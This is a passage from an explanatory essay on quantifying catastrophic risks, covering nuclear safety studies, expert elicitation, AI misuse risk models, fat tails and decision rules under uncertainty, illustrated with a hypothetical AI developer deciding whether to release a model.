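To claim a figure near one in a million, Larch needs to show that its barriers are independent enough for β to be no more than about 1 in 10,000. Even if it never saw a shared failure, it would need to observe about 30,000 failures of a barrier to be 95 percent confident of that. At one failure per 100 attempts, this takes 3 million attempts. Larch would need the same number to show directly that all three barriers fail together less than once in a million. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates gives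 such a small figure without that data only by assuming independence. Engineers therefore need other grounds for the assumption, such as separate buildings, power supplies, manufacturers and staff.

Even a rough calculation can show where people disagree. If an attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000, three serious attempts a year give a 0.3 percent annual chance of theft and twenty give 2 percent. Those are the two estimates in Larch's register, so the head of security and the testers may agree about how well the barriers work and disagree only about how many serious attempts to expect.

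### The Reactor Safety Study

In March 1972, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. The commission had recruited Rasmussen to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components, and he proposed to work through their failures using fault trees, more powerful computers and the growing body of operating data. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its number, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, had taken over the regulation of reactors that year.)

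Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt in each year of operation. The study's executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study conscientious and honest and its method sound. They could not tell whether its core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures well. Other faults made the risk look too high, because the team had used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout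 and given operators no credit for adapting during an accident.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrates both kinds of error. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled several cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up. The operators then used pumps meant for other jobs to keep the core covered with water. An analyst who treated the cooling systems as independent would have thought it almost impossible for them to fail together, and one who ignored improvisation would have expected a worse outcome. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total.

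An industry response, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's figures were probably quite pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. The NRC agreed with the reviewers about the presentation, withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate.

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. WASH-1400 had therefore given a useful warning about this type of accident,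 despite the faults in its overall estimate.

### Does the record match the predictions?

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the core-melt frequency estimated in WASH-1400, one core melt would be expected in that time. The actual number of core melts depends on how one counts them.

| Counting rule | Core melts | Reactor-years (approx.) | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of WASH-1400's figure |
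|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986), Fukushima (2011) | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| The same, plus smaller melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 8 |
| American water-cooled reactors only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |

The first two rows differ because of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and a tsunami then disabled the backup power for three running reactors, whose cores all melted. If WASH-1400's figure were right and every reactor failed independently, the chance of five or more melts in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 0.4 percent, and the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8 percent. Counting accidents is the fairer test because one tsunami caused three of the melts,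 and three accidents are only weak evidence that the figure was too low. But people near Fukushima faced three damaged reactors, a danger that an analyst who studied each reactor separately would have missed.

The last row is the closest match to what Rasmussen's team studied, because Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design, but a single accident is too little evidence to settle anything. Reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another core melt. This is also weak evidence, because there would be more than a one-in-five chance of such a run even if the true rate were 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

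The sociologist John Downer thinks that nuclear experts have avoided the lesson of these accidents. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) he described four ways they defend their calculations after a disaster. They say that the calculation did not really fail, that other plants are different, that people broke the rules, or that engineers have since corrected the mistake. Any of these may be true in a particular case, but someone who can always use one of them will never accept an accident as evidence against the method. Downer's deeper objection is that nobody can verify a claim of extreme reliability by testing, because experts must first judge which differences between the tests and the real world matter.

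Engineers reply that PRA is mainly useful for finding weak points, and that the total matters less. Lewis and colleagues similarly recommended that, where data are inadequate, analysts should map the possible accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to quantify what they could only bound. This works well for a designer. In the cooling example, the valve is the weak point whether a pump fails once in 100 starts or once in 50. It is less useful to a regulator who has to compare the total with a limit, because the total leaves out unknown sequences and the chance that the model itself is wrong. The ranking of weak points can also be wrong, since an owner who underestimates floods will spend the money on something else.

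### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When there are too few records to estimate a probability, analysts ask experts. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior or confident person tends to sway the rest. Structured expert elicitation tries to prevent this by having each expert answer precise questions separately, giving ranges and reasons. In a Delphi study, the experts then see one another's answers and may revise their own.

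The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts to decide whose answers deserve the most weight. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The analyst already knows the answers to some of the questions, but the experts do not. On 20 such questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about two true answers fall outside her ranges. If ten fall outside, she is overconfident.

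An expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert who gives a range from zero to a billion for every question will rarely be wrong but tells us little. An expert whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), by Abigail Colson and Cooke, tested the method on 33 studies. Colson and Cooke first used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the method, and performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study. They then set the weights using 80 percent of the questions with known answers and judged the result on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

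This is good evidence that testing experts is worthwhile. However, on the questions held back, performance weights were less statistically accurate than equal weights, and scored better overall because they produced much narrower ranges. For tail risk, a range that is too narrow may be a worse mistake than one that is too wide. The test questions also have to be about things that somebody can measure, and an expert who answers those well may be no better than anyone else at judging a disaster that has never happened.

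### Adapting the method to AI

An electricity grid consists of generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that modern AI systems don't divide into parts like this, and that they can fail in ways their designers did not foresee. A fault tree that lists only component failures would also miss the harm a system can do when it works very well, such as when it gives a criminal competent help.

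Their assessors start with a structured list of hazards. It covers what the system can do, which subjects it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessors take one item at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then write each route to harm as a chain. A simple chain has three links:

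P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

The assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds of less than one in a trillion, and one of six severity levels, the highest being a global catastrophe. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members disagree, they compare their assumptions, and the final result uses the highest remaining estimate.

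Broad bands suit a subject with so little data, but the uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply their estimates together. If they know each of the three links only to within a factor of ten, the result may lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The last step is also a risk matrix, so some of Cox's objections still apply, although its categories have numbers attached. The overall score is the highest level of any single scenario, so ten separate routes to a disaster score the same as one. In 2025 the method's workbook was an early version in its first user tests, so its estimates had no track record.

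### From test scores to expected damage

The non-profit SaferAI has gone further towards actual figures. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), its researchers linked one test of AI ability to one factor in a risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine complete models. They cover different attackers and targets, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy on other governments. Each has the same basic form:

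Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success.

To succeed, an attacker must complete every step of the attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The model therefore multiplies together the probability of success at each step, assuming the previous step succeeded. Murray and colleagues first estimated these probabilities for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, mostly using data from the previous two or three years.

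To find out how a more capable AI would change each value, the researchers then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that an AI could do a given task and all the easier ones. They asked the experts to estimate how many attackers there would be in that case and how likely each step would be to succeed.

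Collecting the experts' estimates took a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered only one scenario, extortion attacks on small businesses, which had ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore had to provide 50 sets of estimates, discuss them with the others and then do a second round. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

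A computer then drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the damage each time. In each run it took all the values from a single expert. Someone who expects AI to help a lot at one step probably expects it to help at the others too, so mixing answers from different people would cancel out much of their disagreement and make the final range too narrow.

The AI can act as a common cause, because one capable model may help an attacker at every step. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70 percent, that figure rises to about 17 percent, more than five times as high. Estimating each step's probability conditional on the AI's test score captures some of this dependence, but modest errors in the experts' estimates also multiply across the steps.

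In seven of the nine models, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. An AI able to do every task in both benchmarks raised it significantly further. No single factor explained the increases across the models, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The ranges were very wide. For the attacks on small businesses, the human experts' average increase in risk was above the middle half of the simulated results, because a few extreme outcomes pulled the average up. These outcomes became more extreme the more capable the AI was assumed to be. Human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probabilities for individual steps differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 percent lower for quantities such as the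 number of attackers. Eight of the nine models depend on the simulated experts, so those eight may understate the risk.

In two models, covering espionage by states and extortion of large companies, AI *reduced* the expected damage. One reason was that the simulated experts thought the AI of the time might hinder skilled attackers. The researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, a risk for anyone who estimates rare, severe losses. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of costing $1 million and a 10 percent chance of costing $100 million, so the average is $10.9 million. An expert who gives the typical figure of $1 million and forgets the rare one will appear to predict a fall of about 90 percent, without believing that anything has become safer.

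Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and list many limits of their models. The models assume attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, and they leave out new defences. The models also don't treat the rare, most damaging attacks separately, and cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The benchmarks limit how far ahead the models can forecast, since a benchmark cannot measure further progress once an AI can do every task in it.

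It is also unclear how reliable the experts are. The researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This measures how well the experts allow for disagreement, but not how accurate they are. The model gave all nine experts equal weight. Asking them questions with known answers, as in Cooke's method, would have provided some check on their accuracy.

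These figures are still more useful than a label such as "high risk", because a critic can say why a particular number is wrong. Experiments could replace some of the guesses by comparing how often people succeed with and without AI. Murray and colleagues would prefer such experiments, but note that they are expensive, that nobody could run a realistic one on state espionage, and that they can test only existing AI systems.

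## What can be said about disasters that have no precedent?

Larch has stored powerful models for four years, and as far as its staff know, nobody has stolen one. This is weaker evidence of a low risk than a manager might assume. Even if the chance of theft were 53 percent a year, Larch would have about a 1-in-20 chance of going four years without a theft (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

### What a clean record shows

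If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on *p* at 95 percent confidence. For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A company that gives a drug to 1,500 people and sees no liver failure can be 95 percent confident that the drug causes it in fewer than 1 in 500. Larch would need 300 years without a theft to support its limit of 1 percent a year from its record alone.

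The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. Regulators tell drug companies to use it for some side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A clean record also depends on how hard people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the researchers' methods were, how many patients they studied and for how long. Larch should ask the same about its own record, since a careful thief might copy the weights without anyone noticing.

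The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) gives the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days. The rule of three puts the chance of harm on the next day at no more than 3 in 1,000, but that day the farmer kills the turkey for Thanksgiving. Each new AI model differs from the last, so a developer's record of safe releases has the same weakness.

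Taleb used the term *black swan* for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explicable only afterwards. Common examples are the First World War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. In Taleb's example, being killed for Thanksgiving is a surprise to the turkey but not to the farmer. Larch can therefore learn about some surprises by asking outsiders, such as the testers who phoned its help desk. But some events will surprise everyone. Nathaniel Cooke quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

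### Thin and fat tails

Sometimes people know what kind of disaster to expect but not how large it could be. The answer depends on how quickly the probability falls as the size increases. Suppose two hazards each have a 1-in-100 chance every year of killing more than 100 people:

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly chance, thin tail | Yearly chance, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
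| More than 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| More than 300 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 300 |
| More than 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

In the thin-tailed case, every extra 100 deaths makes the accident 100 times less likely, whereas an accident ten times as large is only ten times less likely in the fat-tailed case. The economist Martin Weitzman defined fat tails generally as those in which the probability falls more slowly than exponentially.

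A century of records may not show which kind of hazard people face. Both hazards cause about one accident above 100 deaths in that time, and there is a 90 percent chance that the fat-tailed one causes none above 1,000. Its average is also hard to pin down. Accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people contribute about 2.3 deaths a year, those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 contribute another 2.3, and so does every further tenfold step. The average has no limit unless something limits the size of the accidents. (Many fat tails are less extreme than this one and do have a finite average.)

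### Value-at-risk in the financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks commonly summarised their trading risk in one number, called value-at-risk. A one-day figure of $50 million at 99 percent means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. The figure doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose on that day. Two banks can have the same value-at-risk even if one would lose $60 million on its worst day and the other would fail.

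The number also depends on the data and assumptions behind it. The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. In a report the next year, it told shareholders that its calculations had relied on the securities' top credit ratings and on five years of prices, mostly from a period of growth. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that his bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results usually spread) several days in a row. If daily changes followed the thin-tailed bell curve, one such day would be expected about once in 10¹³⁵ years. It is far more likely that the bell curve was the wrong model, or that the bank had underestimated the spread.

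Value-at-risk is still useful on ordinary days. If a bank expects its losses to exceed the figure two or three times a year and they exceed it ten times in a month, its managers know that something has changed. But it is a mistake to treat the figure as a limit on what the bank could lose.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that fat tails could undermine cost-benefit analysis altogether. He put the chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C at roughly 5 percent, and by more than 20°C at 1 percent, if governments reduced emissions only gradually. He called these figures wildly uncertain, but his argument does not depend on them.

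Nobody knows the true spread of the possible outcomes. Suppose an analyst is 99 percent sure that losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the standard deviation is 5. If it is 1, the chance of a loss above 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. Including the 1 percent chance of a wider spread raises this to about 1 in 630. Weitzman showed that when the spread could take any value and people have only a limited number of observations to estimate it from, averaging over the possibilities produces a fat tail, even though each bell curve has a thin one.

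The argument also relies on an assumption economists often make, that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit. In a common version of this assumption, someone whose consumption falls by half values an extra dollar four times as much, and someone whose consumption falls by 99 percent values it 10,000 times as much. In the fat tail, this value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. It implies that society should be willing to give up almost anything today to protect itself from the worst outcomes.

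He did not take the infinity literally. An analyst can remove it by assuming, as he did, that consumption never falls below some minimum. But the answer then depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows how to set. He thought the only legitimate way to avoid this problem was to have good evidence that the total damage is limited, as it would be if only a small part of a society's wealth were at risk.

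The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs two very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010) pointed out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that a society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting the Earth were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The other assumption is that the tail is fat enough. Nordhaus collected data on economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that severe declines did have a fat tail, but one too thin to produce an infinite expected loss at normal levels of risk aversion. He also noted that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between policies.

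Nordhaus's first point is convincing, since no real society behaves as if extinction were infinitely bad. His data are weaker evidence, because a country in crisis can still trade with others and receive aid, which would not be possible if the whole world were in crisis. And if a limited record can't show how fat a tail is, neither can his. Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less than the dispute suggests. Nordhaus accepted that tail events are sometimes extremely important, and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

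Nordhaus also described a test that any organisation can use. A city deciding how far from a fault to build might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, then include those with a 0.1 percent chance, then 0.01 percent. If the safe distance settles at about 100 metres, the planners can stop. If it keeps growing, they need some other way to decide.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

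The planners' test assumes that somebody has calculated the small probabilities correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

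Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the report's figure had been 10 percent, the same doubts would barely change it.

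The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinised as closely as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

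Their main test case was the fear that particle colliders could create a black hole or a type of matter that would destroy the Earth. One physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. A safety analysis for an earlier collider in New York relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. Five years after the collider started, two researchers noticed a flaw in this reasoning that experts had missed. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so every observer will find that theirs has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

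One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since even an argument that dropping a pencil is safe could be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also admit that their own argument could be flawed. Even with a 90 percent chance that it is, the estimate in the example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

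The weakest part is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues agree is the hardest number to estimate. Someone who puts it at one in a billion will get the report's original answer. The number is easier to defend when people can say what the mistake might be. For example, if Larch's engineers treat their three barriers as independent, they get a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail together. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that they have overlooked an administrator shared by the barriers, which would raise the figure to 1 in 1,000. The total is then about 11 in a million.

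A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments: the black holes would evaporate; if they did not, they would be unlikely to lose their electric charge; and if stable black holes could grow quickly, dense stars would not have survived. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team try to show that the danger is real while another makes an objective assessment.

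### Belief and Plausibility

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are often far from tiny, so the problem is different. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that a single probability hides what such people disagree about.

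Lohn's example is a die with six sides, of which you have seen only three. One has a star and two are blank. You might be asked three different questions:

- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? Only one side certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6. This is the *Belief* in a star.
- How likely is a star? One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
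- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Four sides could have one, so the answer is 4/6. This is the *Plausibility* of a star.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which here comes from the three unseen sides. The estimate of 1/3 assumes that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones. If you instead gave each unseen side an even chance of having a star, the estimate would be 5/12.

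Lohn applies this to the two groups by dividing each view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 1. Probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the sum of the evidence for and against it. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against. The numbers below are possible interpretations, because nobody asked the groups for this breakdown.

| View | For (Belief) | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
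|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concerned, great ignorance | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

The last two rows have the same Belief, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. If these rows were right, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Looking for evidence that AI is safe would then be more useful than repeating the argument that it is dangerous.

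An interval this wide may not help anyone decide what to do. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent. In the second row, Belief is far below that and Plausibility is far above it. Someone who acted on Belief alone would ignore any danger until the evidence for it was strong, while someone who acted on Plausibility alone would treat almost anything that nobody has disproved as nearly certain. The method also leaves a lot to the analyst. When Lohn combines the views of two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe, the Plausibility can be anything from 0.042 to 1, depending on how the analyst treats their remaining doubt and the conflict between them. Lohn acknowledges this shortcoming and recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, which seems sensible and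 takes little extra effort.

### Should anyone forecast catastrophes?

Nathaniel Cooke thinks that people who worry about global catastrophes, especially in the effective altruism movement, rely too much on forecasts. He accepts that numbers help in comparing priorities, but argues that skilled forecasters do best on yes-or-no questions about the near future and much less well on vague questions about events many years away. Many of the best-known estimates of existential risk, such as Toby Ord's one in six, are one person's judgement with little method behind it. Cooke prefers to combine forecasts with methods such as scenarios and war games, which explore what could happen without estimating how likely it is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and reject using such forecasts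 in policy.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better. A number also lets other people check the forecaster, which they can't do with a scenario that makes no prediction. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

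In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, about AI and other risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25. When the institute reviewed the results that year, it found that both groups had also underestimated AI progress on other tests, the superforecasters more than the experts.

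Both sides can use this result. The forecasts were poor, as Cooke would expect, but people could see this only because the forecasters had given numbers. The result does not show that the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was also too low. Faster progress may bring better defences as well as bringing danger closer, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and views on extinction.

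Forecasts are also harder to score when the events are rarer. By the rule of three, showing that something happens less than once in 1,000 times would require about 3,000 similar questions with no event in any of them.

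## How can one choose when probabilities are not agreed?

Larch cannot wait for thousands of similar releases to show which of its assessors was right. It has to decide now whether to release its new model widely, release it in stages to a growing number of customers, or hold it back. Its staff describe three possible futures. In a benign one there is little misuse of AI, in a troubled one misuse is common but does limited harm, and in a severe one criminals use the most capable models in attacks that kill many people. The staff give each combination a payoff in points, counting the benefits and harms to everyone:

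| | Benign | Troubled | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 14 | 2 | −100 |
| Staged release | 7 | 5 | −20 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | −15 |

Holding still loses 15 points in the severe future because criminals would use another company's model, and Larch would have learned little about how to stop them. Real directors would probably argue about the payoffs too, but suppose these directors accept them and disagree only about how likely each future is.

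### Expected value

The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. To find it for an action *a*, multiply its payoff *u* in each future *s* by the probability of that future, and add up the results:

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s).

Let *p* be the probability of the severe future, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The expected values are 8 − 108*p* for wide release, 6 − 26*p* for staged release and −15*p* for holding. Wide release is best only if *p* is below 2/82, or about 2.4 percent. Staged release is best from there up to about 55 percent, and holding is best above that.

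The main objection to the rule is that it requires *p*, the probability in dispute. A director who puts *p* at 0.01 percent will want a wide release, and one who puts it at 10 percent will want a staged one. But the calculation still shows which disagreements affect the decision. Directors who put *p* at 5 percent and 40 percent don't need to settle their difference, because both should prefer a staged release.

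The 2.4 percent figure also depends on the other assumptions. It rises to about 8 percent if any future that isn't severe is certain to be benign. If any such future is certain to be troubled instead, wide release is never best. The figure falls to about 0.2 percent if a severe future after a wide release would mean a loss of 1,000 points instead of 100.

Some people respond to a lack of information by treating every possibility as equally likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this essentially arbitrary, and Larch's case shows why. If the staff assign a probability of one-third to each of three futures, staged release has the highest expected value. But if they split the severe future into three by type of attack, each of the five futures gets 20 percent. The severe futures then total 60 percent, and holding has the highest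 expected value, even though the staff have learned nothing new.

### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. Under *maximin*, you find the worst payoff of each action and choose the action whose worst payoff is highest:

choose *a* to maximise minₛ u(a, s).

Holding the model has the least bad worst payoff, at −15, compared with −20 for a staged release and −100 for the other option, so Larch would hold it. If better monitoring improved the worst payoff of a staged release to −14, Larch would choose the staged release instead.

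Maximin ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose a staged release would lead to cures for several diseases in the benign future, raising its value there from 7 points to 7,000. Larch would still hold the model, because holding loses at most 15 points and a staged release could lose 20. The rule also works badly for anyone who faces many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with very bad but not catastrophic hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the other hazards.

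Many economists object that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this is mistaken when people have no probabilities at all, because nobody can then say they are turning down good odds. He accepts that the objection has some force when people know the probability is low, for example between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, but not exactly what it is.

### Minimax regret

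Leonard Savage, who later gave the classic argument for using a single probability, proposed another rule in 1951. Regret is the difference between the result of the option chosen and that of the best option for the future that occurred:

r(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s).

Under *minimax regret*, you choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. In the benign future, for instance, the best option is a wide release, worth 14 points, so holding has a regret of 14.

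| | Benign | Troubled | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 0 | 3 | 85 | 85 |
| Staged release | 7 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Hold | 14 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

Larch would release in stages. This seems a sensible compromise, but the rule isn't always cautious. If a wide release were worth 100 points in the benign future, the regret of a staged release there would be 93. Larch would then choose the wide release, because its largest regret would still be 85.

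The main objection is that the choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, to cancel the model and spend the money on defending the public from other companies' models. Its payoffs are −30 in the benign future, −10 in the troubled one and 0 in the severe one. The best result in the severe future is now 0 instead of −15, so the largest regret is 20 for a staged release and 15 for holding. The new option's largest regret is 44. Larch would therefore switch from staging to holding, even though it doesn't take the new option.

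One could defend the switch, because people judging Larch after a disaster would compare what it did with everything it could have done. But allowing the switch gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of options. A manager who wanted a particular answer might get it by adding a proposal that nobody would adopt.

### A range of probabilities

Larch's directors do know something about the probabilities, even if they can't agree on one figure. Two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), worked out a rule that uses a whole set of probabilities, *C*. You calculate each action's expected value under every probability distribution *P* in the set, note the lowest, and choose the action whose lowest value is highest:

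choose *a* to maximise min_{P ∈ C} Σ P(s) × u(a, s).

Suppose the directors' estimates of *p* run from 1 to 10 percent, with the other two futures again equally likely. All three options do worst at 10 percent, where wide release is worth −2.8, staged release 3.4 and holding −1.5, so Larch would release in stages. The rule is the same as expected value if *C* contains only one distribution, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible distribution.

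Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule, for some set *C*, exactly when her preferences meet certain conditions. Most are standard, such as ranking options consistently. One of the others, uncertainty aversion, requires that if she likes two bets equally, she likes a random mixture of them at least as much. This allows her to prefer known odds, so the rule permits the common choices in Ellsberg's urn that no single probability can explain.

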